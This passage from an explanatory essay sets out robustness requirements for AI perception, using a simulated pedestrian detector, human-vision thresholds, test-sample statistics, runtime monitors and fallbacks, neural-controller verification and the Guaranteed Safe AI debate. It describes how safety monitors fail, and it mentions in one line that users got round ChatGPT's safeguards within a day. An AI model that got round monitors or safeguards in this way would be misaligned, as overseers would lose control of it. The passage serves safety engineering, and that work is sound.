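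To find that limit, they degraded images in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise. They showed the images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They measured the degradation as "visual change", on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost). This measure is more useful than the image software's settings, because the same increase in brightness can make a dark photograph clearer and a bright one harder to read. For each kind of degradation, they looked for the level at which people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, which was 0.84 for frost.

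The resulting requirement is that a system must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on recognising cars, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. They left object detectors, which must also locate the objects they recognise, to future work.

We can learn little from that result, because the test was almost impossible to pass. It required 95% confidence that accuracy had not fallen at all, so a classifier had to do clearly better on degraded images than on the originals. In the test with added noise, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, classified 99.5% of the originals correctly. Given the variation between samples that Hu and colleagues report, it would have needed 100.5% accuracy on the noisy images to pass. The rule for people was more lenient, because a drop too small to be statistically significant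 didn't count against them.

Frost lowered the accuracy of six classifiers for ordinary photographs by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of seven classifiers for the tiny CIFAR-10 images by 1.9 to 5.3 points, although the frost limit there was only 0.61. All of them lost some accuracy, so a usable requirement would need to state a tolerated loss, such as one point.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 7,718 people, 14 kinds of degradation and 21 classifiers. No classifier matched human accuracy over the whole range, but the best three did better than people on one kind of noise once visual change exceeded 0.85. A limit based on human sight can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict. They also found that several kinds of noise affected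 people similarly but classifiers differently, so a requirement has to name the kind of noise.

### The rewritten requirement

The table combines SMIRK's values with the frost limit and some invented numbers, using the parts of a requirement described earlier.

| Part | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | Recognition of a pedestrian less than 4 seconds from impact | SMIRK |
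| Nominal condition | Clear day, overhead sun, clean lens, rural road, one upright pedestrian | SMIRK |
| Uncertainty set: movement | Car up to 70 km/h; pedestrian up to 15 km/h in any direction | SMIRK |
| Uncertainty set: image | Frost up to a visual change of 0.84 | Human experiment with cars |
| | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | Illustrative |
| Combinations | All of the above, in any combination | Illustrative |
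| Tolerated loss | At most 7% of images missed within 50 m, in every condition | SMIRK, extended to the new set |
| | At most 1 failed approach in 10,000, averaged over expected use | Illustrative |
| False alarms | At most 0.1% of images within 80 m | SMIRK |
| Margin | The 7% limit still holds with frost at 0.88 or the sun at 8 degrees | Illustrative |
| Evidence | A worst-case search, then 30,000 independent approaches without a failure | Illustrative |
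| Behaviour outside the set | A monitor warns the driver within 1 second | Illustrative |

An approach is one encounter between the car and a pedestrian. It fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in five images in a row, which is half a second at SMIRK's rate of ten images per second. The frost limit is a placeholder, because people may need a clearer image to recognise a pedestrian than to recognise a car. A manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians.

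The limit on failed approaches is necessary because the 7% limit doesn't restrict how misses are distributed. If each image had an independent 7% chance of a miss, five misses in a row would occur in about one four-second approach in 18,000. But misses tend to come in runs. With SMIRK's anomaly detector on, the system missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but the measured share was 2.3%. Long runs cause accidents. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracking program loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

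### Searching for failures

A tester can start by varying one condition at a time. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four recent object detectors became steadily less accurate as artificial damage to the images increased. If accuracy declines this gradually, the tester can add frost until misses exceed 7% to find the margin for frost alone.

Combinations of conditions can be much worse than single conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes how one vehicle's perception broke down severely when several extreme conditions coincided. But there are usually too many combinations to test them all. Borg and colleagues divided SMIRK's conditions into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, starting point, distance, speeds and direction. They tested 25, chosen to include every pair of values at least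 once, but 25 tests can't cover every pair because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions already make 30. Only one scenario in the published list has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car.

In that scenario, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had hardly slowed down when it hit her. In another scenario, the car hit a pedestrian at 3 metres per second. Borg and colleagues still counted both tests as passed, because SMIRK only had to start braking, and it did so at the first opportunity in all 25 tests. A requirement for the whole car, rather than its detector, should therefore also limit the speed of impact.

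A computer search can find bad combinations more efficiently than testing a fixed list. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm on a similar simulated braking system. The algorithm generated scenarios, scored each one by how badly the system behaved, and created new scenarios from the highest-scoring ones. The researchers then separated valid failures from those that occurred outside the intended conditions. The detector consistently missed children in clear weather and in 50% fog, which the researchers considered a plausible driving condition.

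After a valid failure, engineers can improve the system or shrink the uncertainty set. Bennaceur and colleagues did both. Training on 1,000 examples of children eliminated the collisions in clear weather, and the revised requirement has explicit limits on visibility. Excluding dense fog is reasonable if the car can detect it and the buyer accepts the restriction, but excluding children would make the system unacceptable, even though it would make the requirement easy to meet.

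### How much clean tests prove

A search looks for the worst condition, but the limit of one failed approach in 10,000 is an average, so testing it requires a random sample of approaches from expected use. The scenarios from the search can't count towards this sample because the algorithm chose them for being difficult.

If each approach fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent approaches all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

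(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. To show that *p* is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 approaches without a failure. If one approach fails, the tester needs about 47,400 in total.

SMIRK started braking in all 25 scenarios, and did so again when Borg and colleagues varied the numbers in each by up to 10%. Even if these had been 50 random approaches, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of cases. Bennaceur and colleagues report that braking gently at low confidence and fully at high confidence reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8% (two collisions in 25 runs). The 95% upper limit on that rate is about 23%.

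Consecutive images are nearly identical, so counting images instead of approaches greatly overstates the sample size. At SMIRK's rate, 30,000 images are only 50 minutes of video. The final test set had 208,884 images, but all its pedestrians were copies of three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. If a detector's failures depend mainly on who is in front of it, the sample size is closer to three. Three successes would only show that the detector fails on less than 63% of people.

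SMIRK's results show how much the choice of pedestrian figures matters. With the anomaly detector on, the system missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres in the final test, but 0.3% in the developers' internal test, which used two other figures.

A biased sample can invalidate the calculation even when every test is independent. Suppose that 10% of real approaches happen in low sun, but only 0.1% of test approaches do. A set of 30,000 clean tests includes just 30 in low sun, so the failure rate in that condition could still be about 10%. If all failures happen in low sun, the overall rate in use could be 10% of 10%, or 1 in 100, which is 100 times the rate the tester thought the data had ruled out. If the sample contains no low-sun approaches, the tests provide no evidence about the failure rate in that condition.

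Simulated tests are especially vulnerable to this problem. *PCICF* (2025) points out that SMIRK's data contain only single pedestrians and don't represent inner-city junctions. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), Kees, Hoemann and colleagues trained a program to judge whether images resemble a collection of real American road scenes, and found hardly any overlap between simulated images and the real ones. A manufacturer that tests in simulation therefore also has to show that the detector fails about as often on simulated images as on real ones.

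### Monitors and fallbacks

Outside the uncertainty set, the requirement relies on a monitor that checks whether the assumptions still hold and a fallback for when they don't.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its best-known design is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the machine, with a simpler, verified controller as backup. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the designer defines a safe region, which contains no collisions or other unacceptable outcomes. A smaller recovery region lies inside it, and from there the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recovery region.

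Suppose a car travels at 16 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, its backup controller can brake at 6 m/s², and switching takes 0.3 seconds. The car covers 4.8 metres during the switch and 21.3 metres while braking, so the monitor has to act while the obstacle is still at least 26 metres away. At 20 metres, the car is still undamaged, but the backup can no longer prevent a collision.

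*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, describes how to use runtime assurance to limit the behaviour of complex functions that engineers can't fully verify.

Perception is harder to protect this way. An aircraft can calculate its height above the ground from its position and a map, but a car whose detector has missed a pedestrian may have no sign that anything is wrong. Kees and colleagues call such errors "silent". Running several copies of the detector helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, therefore recommends using different algorithms or sensors. SMIRK's radar, for instance, still reports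 an object when the camera network fails to recognise it.

The right fallback depends on which error is worse. If an image looks unfamiliar, SMIRK's anomaly detector prevents the car from braking. Borg and colleagues chose this because SMIRK only assists a driver, who can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about sudden, needless braking. Kees and colleagues consider highly automated cars, in which nobody may be ready to brake. When image quality is poor, their system instead lowers the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. This reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so the threshold must have a lower limit.

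### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's anomaly detector is meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. It is a network trained to compress and reconstruct the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike them.

In the final test, the anomaly detector reduced false positives within 80 metres from 0.21% of images to 0.015%. Without it, SMIRK would have failed its 0.1% limit. But it raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, adding nine misses for every false positive it removed. About 92% of the new misses were images of the construction worker, perhaps because his clothes were unlike anything in the training data. An anomaly detector can't determine whether something unfamiliar is harmless, and here it stopped SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian.

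The damage was limited, because 3.2% was still below the 7% limit and SMIRK braked in all four simulated scenarios with the worker. The trade-off also depends on the sample. Only 3% of the test images had no pedestrian, so the anomaly detector had few chances to prevent a false alarm.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring such trade-offs with three numbers. Safety gain is the hazard a monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful performance lost. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so a monitor that causes more danger than it prevents has a negative safety gain. The numbers apply only to the monitor, model and conditions tested, so a new version of the detector needs a new evaluation.

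Other evidence on learned monitors is mixed. Borg and colleagues first gave their anomaly detector the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background made unusual objects hard to detect. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, and the developers switched the anomaly detector off within 10 metres because it was too unreliable there. Kees and colleagues tried to detect six kinds of image damage using the internal features of a ResNet-18 network, but couldn't do so reliably for any of them.

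There are also theoretical limits, including the no-free-lunch theorem described earlier. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that such detection is impossible to learn in several general settings, but add that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. One obstacle is that an unfamiliar input can look familiar. For example, a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van may produce nearly the same image as a real pedestrian.

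*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed is allowed to depend on the situation. This is encouraging for research, but a buyer still can't calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

### A requirement for the monitor

Where possible, the monitor should check named physical conditions instead of general unfamiliarity. A car can calculate the sun's height from its position and the time, and it can measure its own speed. These checks have known errors, and a driver can understand a warning about low sun. Kees and colleagues had more success when they replaced the ResNet-18 features with 12 named image properties, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and their monitor then responded to all six kinds of damage, including dirt, blur and lens flare. They used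 only five images, so this shows that the idea is workable but not how often it fails.

A car on the road can't check the frost limit directly, because visual change is measured by comparing a degraded image with the original. A tester has both images, but the car has only the degraded one. Its monitor therefore has to measure a substitute, such as image sharpness or the share of the lens covered by ice. Engineers have to establish how closely the substitute tracks visual change, or write the limit in terms of the substitute from the start.

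The monitor also needs a bounded requirement. Suppose 1% of approaches happen outside the set and the detector fails in 20% of those. Without a monitor, this adds 20 failures per 10,000 approaches, when the limit for expected use is one. A monitor that misses 5% of these cases reduces the addition to one, if the fallback always works. To reduce it to 0.1, the monitor can miss at most 0.5%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 600 independent cases without a miss.

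A requirement for the monitor might then read: "Between −20 and 50 °C, the monitor reports a sun height below 10 degrees within 1 second. It misses at most 0.5% of such cases and gives a false warning in at most 1% of approaches inside the set." The limit on false warnings matters because a monitor that warned all the time would never miss a case, but drivers would soon ignore it.

The monitor's measurement error also affects how large the detector's margin must be. If the calculated sun height can be wrong by 1.5 degrees, the warning may not come until the sun is at 8.5 degrees. The detector's margin extends to 8 degrees, so it covers this error. With an error of 3 degrees, the sun could be as low as 7 degrees without a warning, and the engineers would have to improve the measurement, extend the margin or trigger the warning earlier.

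Named conditions can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of. A learned anomaly detector can be a useful extra alarm for such hazards, but engineers shouldn't subtract the failures they hope it will catch from the calculated failure rate.

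## Where the comparison with control engineering fails

The pedestrian detector's requirement combines a bounded set, a threshold and a margin, as requirements in control engineering do. But control engineers can often derive their limits from equations, and nobody has equations for what pedestrians look like. This is one of six differences between the two fields, all of which have replies, some much better than others.

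### No equations for pedestrians

Control engineers can use physics to build a nominal model that stays useful beyond the conditions they have tested. If a spacecraft's mass doubles, they can calculate that the same thrust will produce half the acceleration without flying the heavier craft. AI developers have no comparable law for predicting how a detector's accuracy will change when more people start wearing long coats.

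The best reply is that control engineers don't have perfect models either. Parrilo stresses that every model, however detailed, is only an approximation. Engineers build many of their models from measurements, and the uncertainty set only has to contain the real system. Machine learning has one advantage here, because engineers know every weight in a trained network but never know an aircraft exactly.

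This reply works for conditions that engineers can measure and limit, such as the height of the sun. It works less well for everything else about the inputs, because without a law, errors in a new place may be larger than those already measured elsewhere. For example, the census models failed in new places because the relation between inputs and answers had changed. How much this matters depends on the task. Parrilo points out that with 90,000 US flights a day, a success rate of 99.9% would mean 90 crashes daily.

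### Correct answers that change inside the set

The director wants the television camera in the same position whatever the delay turns out to be, so one measure of error works for the whole uncertainty set. In machine learning, the correct answer can change within the set, as when two added strokes turn a 3 into an 8. For chatbots, the correct answer may be unclear. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for giving advanced AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, notes that whether advice proves harmful can depend on many facts about the world.

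A requirement can deal with this by specifying how the correct output depends on the input, instead of specifying a constant output. For example, the ACAS Xu properties rule out certain advisories for certain distances and speeds. Control engineers sometimes have to do the same. An aircraft that loses an engine may be unable to hold its altitude, so the correct behaviour becomes a controlled descent.

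This doesn't help when nobody can write the relation down. The author then has to ask people to judge a sample of cases, which can provide statistical evidence but not a proof.

### Attackers and drivers who adapt

Suppose a requirement for a fleet of cars leaves out a combination of conditions that occurs once in a million drives. If the fleet makes 100,000 drives a day, the combination will occur by chance about once every ten days. An attacker who knows about the gap and is able to create those conditions can do so whenever they choose.

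Inside the set, this difference doesn't matter, because a worst-case guarantee holds whether the perturbation comes from the weather or from an attacker. This is why Parrilo classes robust control with games between several decision makers. Outside the set, a requirement can limit the attacker's effort instead of the inputs, as attack budgets for language models do, though such limits go out of date.

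People can also change a system's operating conditions without meaning any harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A million miles without an accident would then be weak evidence that the next million will be safe. They also note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had tested it for months.

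### Combining guarantees for components

The small-gain theorem lets control engineers prove that a loop is stable by multiplying the bounds for its parts. The bounds for a neural network's layers can be multiplied in the same way, but the result quickly becomes too loose to be useful as layers are added. If each of 20 layers can enlarge a change by a factor of at most 1.5, the bound for the network is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The true figure may be far lower, because the change that one layer enlarges most is usually not the one that the next layer enlarges most.

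Failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention redundant detectors that use different sensors. If each of two detectors fails once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other, they fail together once in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, the detectors fail together about once in 10,000 cases.

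A more basic problem is that one component's guarantee often depends on another component that has none. Engineers might prove that a car's planner avoids every pedestrian the detector locates to within half a metre, but nobody can prove that the detector is this accurate on every image. The proof is still useful because it gives the detector's developers a target. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists building systems from smaller verified components as a research aim, not an existing method.

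### Neural networks inside feedback loops

Control theory applies directly to a neural network that is part of a feedback loop. Engineers can separate the network from the rest of the loop, as they would any other uncertain component, and describe it by an inequality.

Most common neurons have an output that never falls when the input rises, and never changes by more than the input does. For any two inputs to such a neuron,

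(change in output) × (change in input − change in output) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint. For some other components, such as delays, a similar inequality holds only when added up over time. Engineers call that an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). A computer then searches for an energy-like quantity that must shrink whenever all the inequalities hold.

An invented system with one neuron shows the advantage over the small-gain theorem. At each step, the system keeps 80% of its state *x*, subtracts half of the neuron's output and adds a disturbance. The neuron's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in *x*. Without disturbances, the difference between two runs therefore shrinks to between 30% and 80% of its size at each step, so the system is stable. The small-gain theorem uses only the fact that the neuron never enlarges a change. This is also true of a neuron whose output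 falls as *x* rises, which could make the difference grow by 30% at each step, so the theorem cannot establish that the system is stable.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, September 2026) applies constraints of this kind to a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft docking with another. A conventional controller and a network of 514 neurons together command the thrust. Along each of two axes, the actual thrust may independently be up to 5% stronger or weaker than commanded. The aim is to limit how much a disturbance to the thrust can change the craft's position and velocity, with each change measured as a root sum of squares over time.

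Wang and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the limit. The full calculation uses a separate inequality for every neuron. Their own method splits the problem so that the part involving the spacecraft doesn't grow with the number of layers. The small-gain method reduces the whole network to one number. They also tested all three on two artificial systems with much deeper networks.

| System | Neurons | Full calculation | New method | Small gain |
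|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | 514 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |
| First test system | 3,000 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| First test system | 250,000 | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Second test system | 3,000 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| Second test system | 250,000 | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

Every number is a proven upper limit, so lower is better. For docking, the new method's limit is 7% higher than the full calculation's, and the small-gain limit is 56% higher than the full calculation's. The calculations ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest networks have 5,000 layers of 50 neurons each, or about 12.5 million weights.

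The docking example avoids most of the difficulties of perception because the equations of motion come from physics and the network receives the craft's exact position and velocity instead of camera images. A guarantee for a craft that docks by camera would also need a bound on the errors in reading the images.

Other methods deal with nonlinear systems or make different compromises:

- **Reachability analysis** calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the system is safe for that many steps. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) cites a method called Reach-SDP as a successful example.
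- **Partitioning** divides the range of possible states into pieces and checks each one. In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025), the check covers nonlinear systems and becomes part of the network's training.
- **Exact descriptions** of the network avoid a source of conservatism in IQCs, whose certificates apply to a large set of networks at once. According to *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025), one such method can handle networks of up to hundreds of neurons.

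Some of these proofs have small gaps. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves out a small region around the target state, because the quantity that must decrease hardly changes there. The proof can show that the system gets close to its target, but not that it settles exactly there.

### Hard problems and loose bounds

Exact analysis is hard in both control engineering and machine learning, so the ability to calculate margins doesn't separate the two fields. Computing the structured singular value, μ, is NP-hard. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a loop with a single neuron settles at its equilibrium is also NP-hard in general.

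The practical difference is how tight the bounds are. In control engineering, the upper and lower bounds on μ are often close together. The docking result suggests that bounds for small networks in a control loop can be similarly useful, although the true value may be even lower than the full calculation's 1.15. Bounds for image models are much looser, and even the best verifier often failed to prove that small vision transformers withstand tiny changes to an image.

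Large language models are even harder to verify. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small one, with a few billion weights, is far too large for current verification tools. He adds that any proof ignoring how the computer rounds numbers would be irrelevant to the real model. That objection is too strong for small systems, where engineers can include rounding as one more bounded error, but in a very large network the bound on the accumulated error may be too loose to be useful.

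### Controllers that keep learning

A proof about a fixed system may fail once the system changes. Control engineers learned this from adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while they run. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller would stabilise any plant in a broad class, even if the designer didn't know the plant's parameters.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) shows that stability proofs for adaptive controllers assume the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which determines how far its output lags behind very fast inputs. This assumption is unrealistic because models are least reliable for such inputs.

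One simulation used a plant that responds over about a second and included a part that the controller's designer had left out of the model. This part is about 15 times faster than the rest of the plant and changes the response to a 1 rad/s wave by only 13%. When the command included a wave at 16.1 rad/s, the control loop became unstable within 20 seconds. A wave at 8 rad/s with a slightly larger amplitude caused no instability.

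Disturbances were a worse problem, because a designer can't choose them. With a constant command and a small disturbance at 8 rad/s, the output seemed to settle, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

The drift comes from the rule for adjusting the gains. Each gain changes at a rate equal to the error multiplied by a measured signal. If a disturbance adds sine waves of the same frequency and timing to both, with amplitudes *a* and *c*, their product averages *ac*/2 instead of zero. With *a* and *c* both at 0.2, the gain drifts by 0.02 per second, or 1.2 per minute. Halving the disturbance cuts the drift to a quarter but doesn't stop it. Rohrs and colleagues found that a disturbance of any size and frequency, including a constant one, eventually made the loop unstable.

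They advised engineers to use such controllers only with a safeguard, such as a switch to a backup known to be stable. In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström gave the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". He suggested monitoring whether the signals contain enough information to learn from and, when they don't, adding a test signal or pausing the adaptation.

Later research repaired part of the theory. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) solves the problem for linear plants whose whole state can be measured, using an algorithm that keeps the adjustable gains within fixed limits. *Control of Unknown Dynamical Systems* (Ho, 2024) develops learning controllers with worst-case guarantees even when the initial uncertainty is arbitrarily large.

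Developers of AI systems have a simpler remedy because most networks have fixed weights between releases. A requirement can apply to one version, and the developer can test each new version before release. A system that learns continuously from its users changes after release, so its developer would need to limit how far it can change between tests.

A robustness requirement for a general-purpose model has to name the task as well as the model version. A company might use a language model to summarise letters one month and to make payments the next. The measure of performance, the uncertainty set and the tolerable failure rate would all change, even though the weights stayed the same.

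### Margins that jump

Control engineers can also get the margin itself wrong. *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins*, a tutorial for a software toolbox, analyses a weight on a spring whose damping has a nominal value of 1 and can vary by up to 100% either way. If the damping falls to zero, the weight oscillates forever, so the true margin is 1. When the software checked 40 frequencies between 0.1 and 10 rad/s, it reported an infinite margin.

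The weight can only become unstable at exactly 1 rad/s, and μ is zero at every other frequency. A finer frequency grid doesn't help unless it includes that value. The tutorial fixes this by replacing 5% of the uncertainty in the damping with a small unmodelled dynamic effect, which makes instability possible at nearby frequencies too. The reported margin is then 2.36 with a grid of 40 frequencies, which is still too high, and 1.006 with 200.

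Margins can also jump when the problem's data change slightly, as Barmish, Khargonekar, Shi and Tempo showed around 1990. In an invented example, a machine's damping is (1 − δ)²(3 − δ), where δ is uncertain and nominally 0. The damping reaches zero at δ = 1, so the margin is 1. If the designer adds a little friction that raises the damping by 0.001, the damping stays above zero until δ is just over 3. This triples the margin, although the machine is still almost undamped at δ = 1. Here too, allowing for a few per cent of unmodelled dynamics would bring the margin back to about 1.

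### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the strongest proposal for extending this approach to advanced AI. Their "guaranteed safe" system needs a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

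World models range from level 0, with no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. The levels in between include black-box simulators trained on data (level 1), models that experts have fully checked (level 3), and simplified models that provably follow from the laws of physics (level 4). A level 5 guarantee is possible only for properties like the limit on steering commands.

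Since nobody can predict people exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is an uncertainty set, though they don't call it one.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

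Dickson argues that biology is harder still. Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm people would mean simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter objected that the actual proposal is narrower, for example a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This narrower goal is much more feasible, but an attacker could try a pathogen the proof doesn't cover.

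Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the time studying the threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this criticism and gave three replies:

- **A world model can include its own uncertainty.** If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so the method favours short periods.
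- **Dangerous AI would itself need accurate predictions.** If an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, accurate world models must be possible. But the AI only has to predict the results of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't check.
- **Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world.** A world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one, but the assumptions can still be false.

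*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the paper, adds that a world model has to be sound but needn't be exact. For instance, it may predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A monitor can check the model's predictions while the system runs and switch to a backup if they are wrong.

In a comment on that reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He supports monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. This objection is weak, because a proof holds only under its assumptions, and a monitor can detect when those assumptions stop being true.

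The objection about usefulness is stronger. Another commenter asks how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology. The model "people may do anything" is sound, but hardly any useful AI could be proved safe under it. The camera's delay bound posed the same problem on a smaller scale, but measurements can show whether a suitable bound exists for the delay. Nobody has shown that a set containing all actual human behaviour can be narrow enough to be useful.

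### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Advances in world models haven't settled this question. The Singapore Consensus said in 2025 that formally guaranteed models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn a simplified model and measure its error, which is needed to set the size of an uncertainty set. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, memory, planning or later updates.

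The main practical test has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and led until 2026. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical systems such as energy grids. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than expected, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, but the first projects of this kind will run to completion.

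The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. In its revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from specialised AI to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. She also thinks governments are less likely to agree in time to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", an original goal of the programme.

Critics can fairly say that ARIA has postponed the demonstration they asked for. But ARIA attributes this to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to build world models, and it still aims to work on physical systems later.

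Software is also where the comparison with control engineering has the fewest problems. The definition of a programming language provides an exact nominal model, a specification can often state the correct result for every input, and proofs about components can be combined. In HACMS, an earlier American programme that Ammann cites, verified software on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Attackers can still exploit whatever a proof leaves out, such as a hardware fault, so ARIA's 2026 funding call has one track for teams that build verified components and another for teams that test systems by attacking them.
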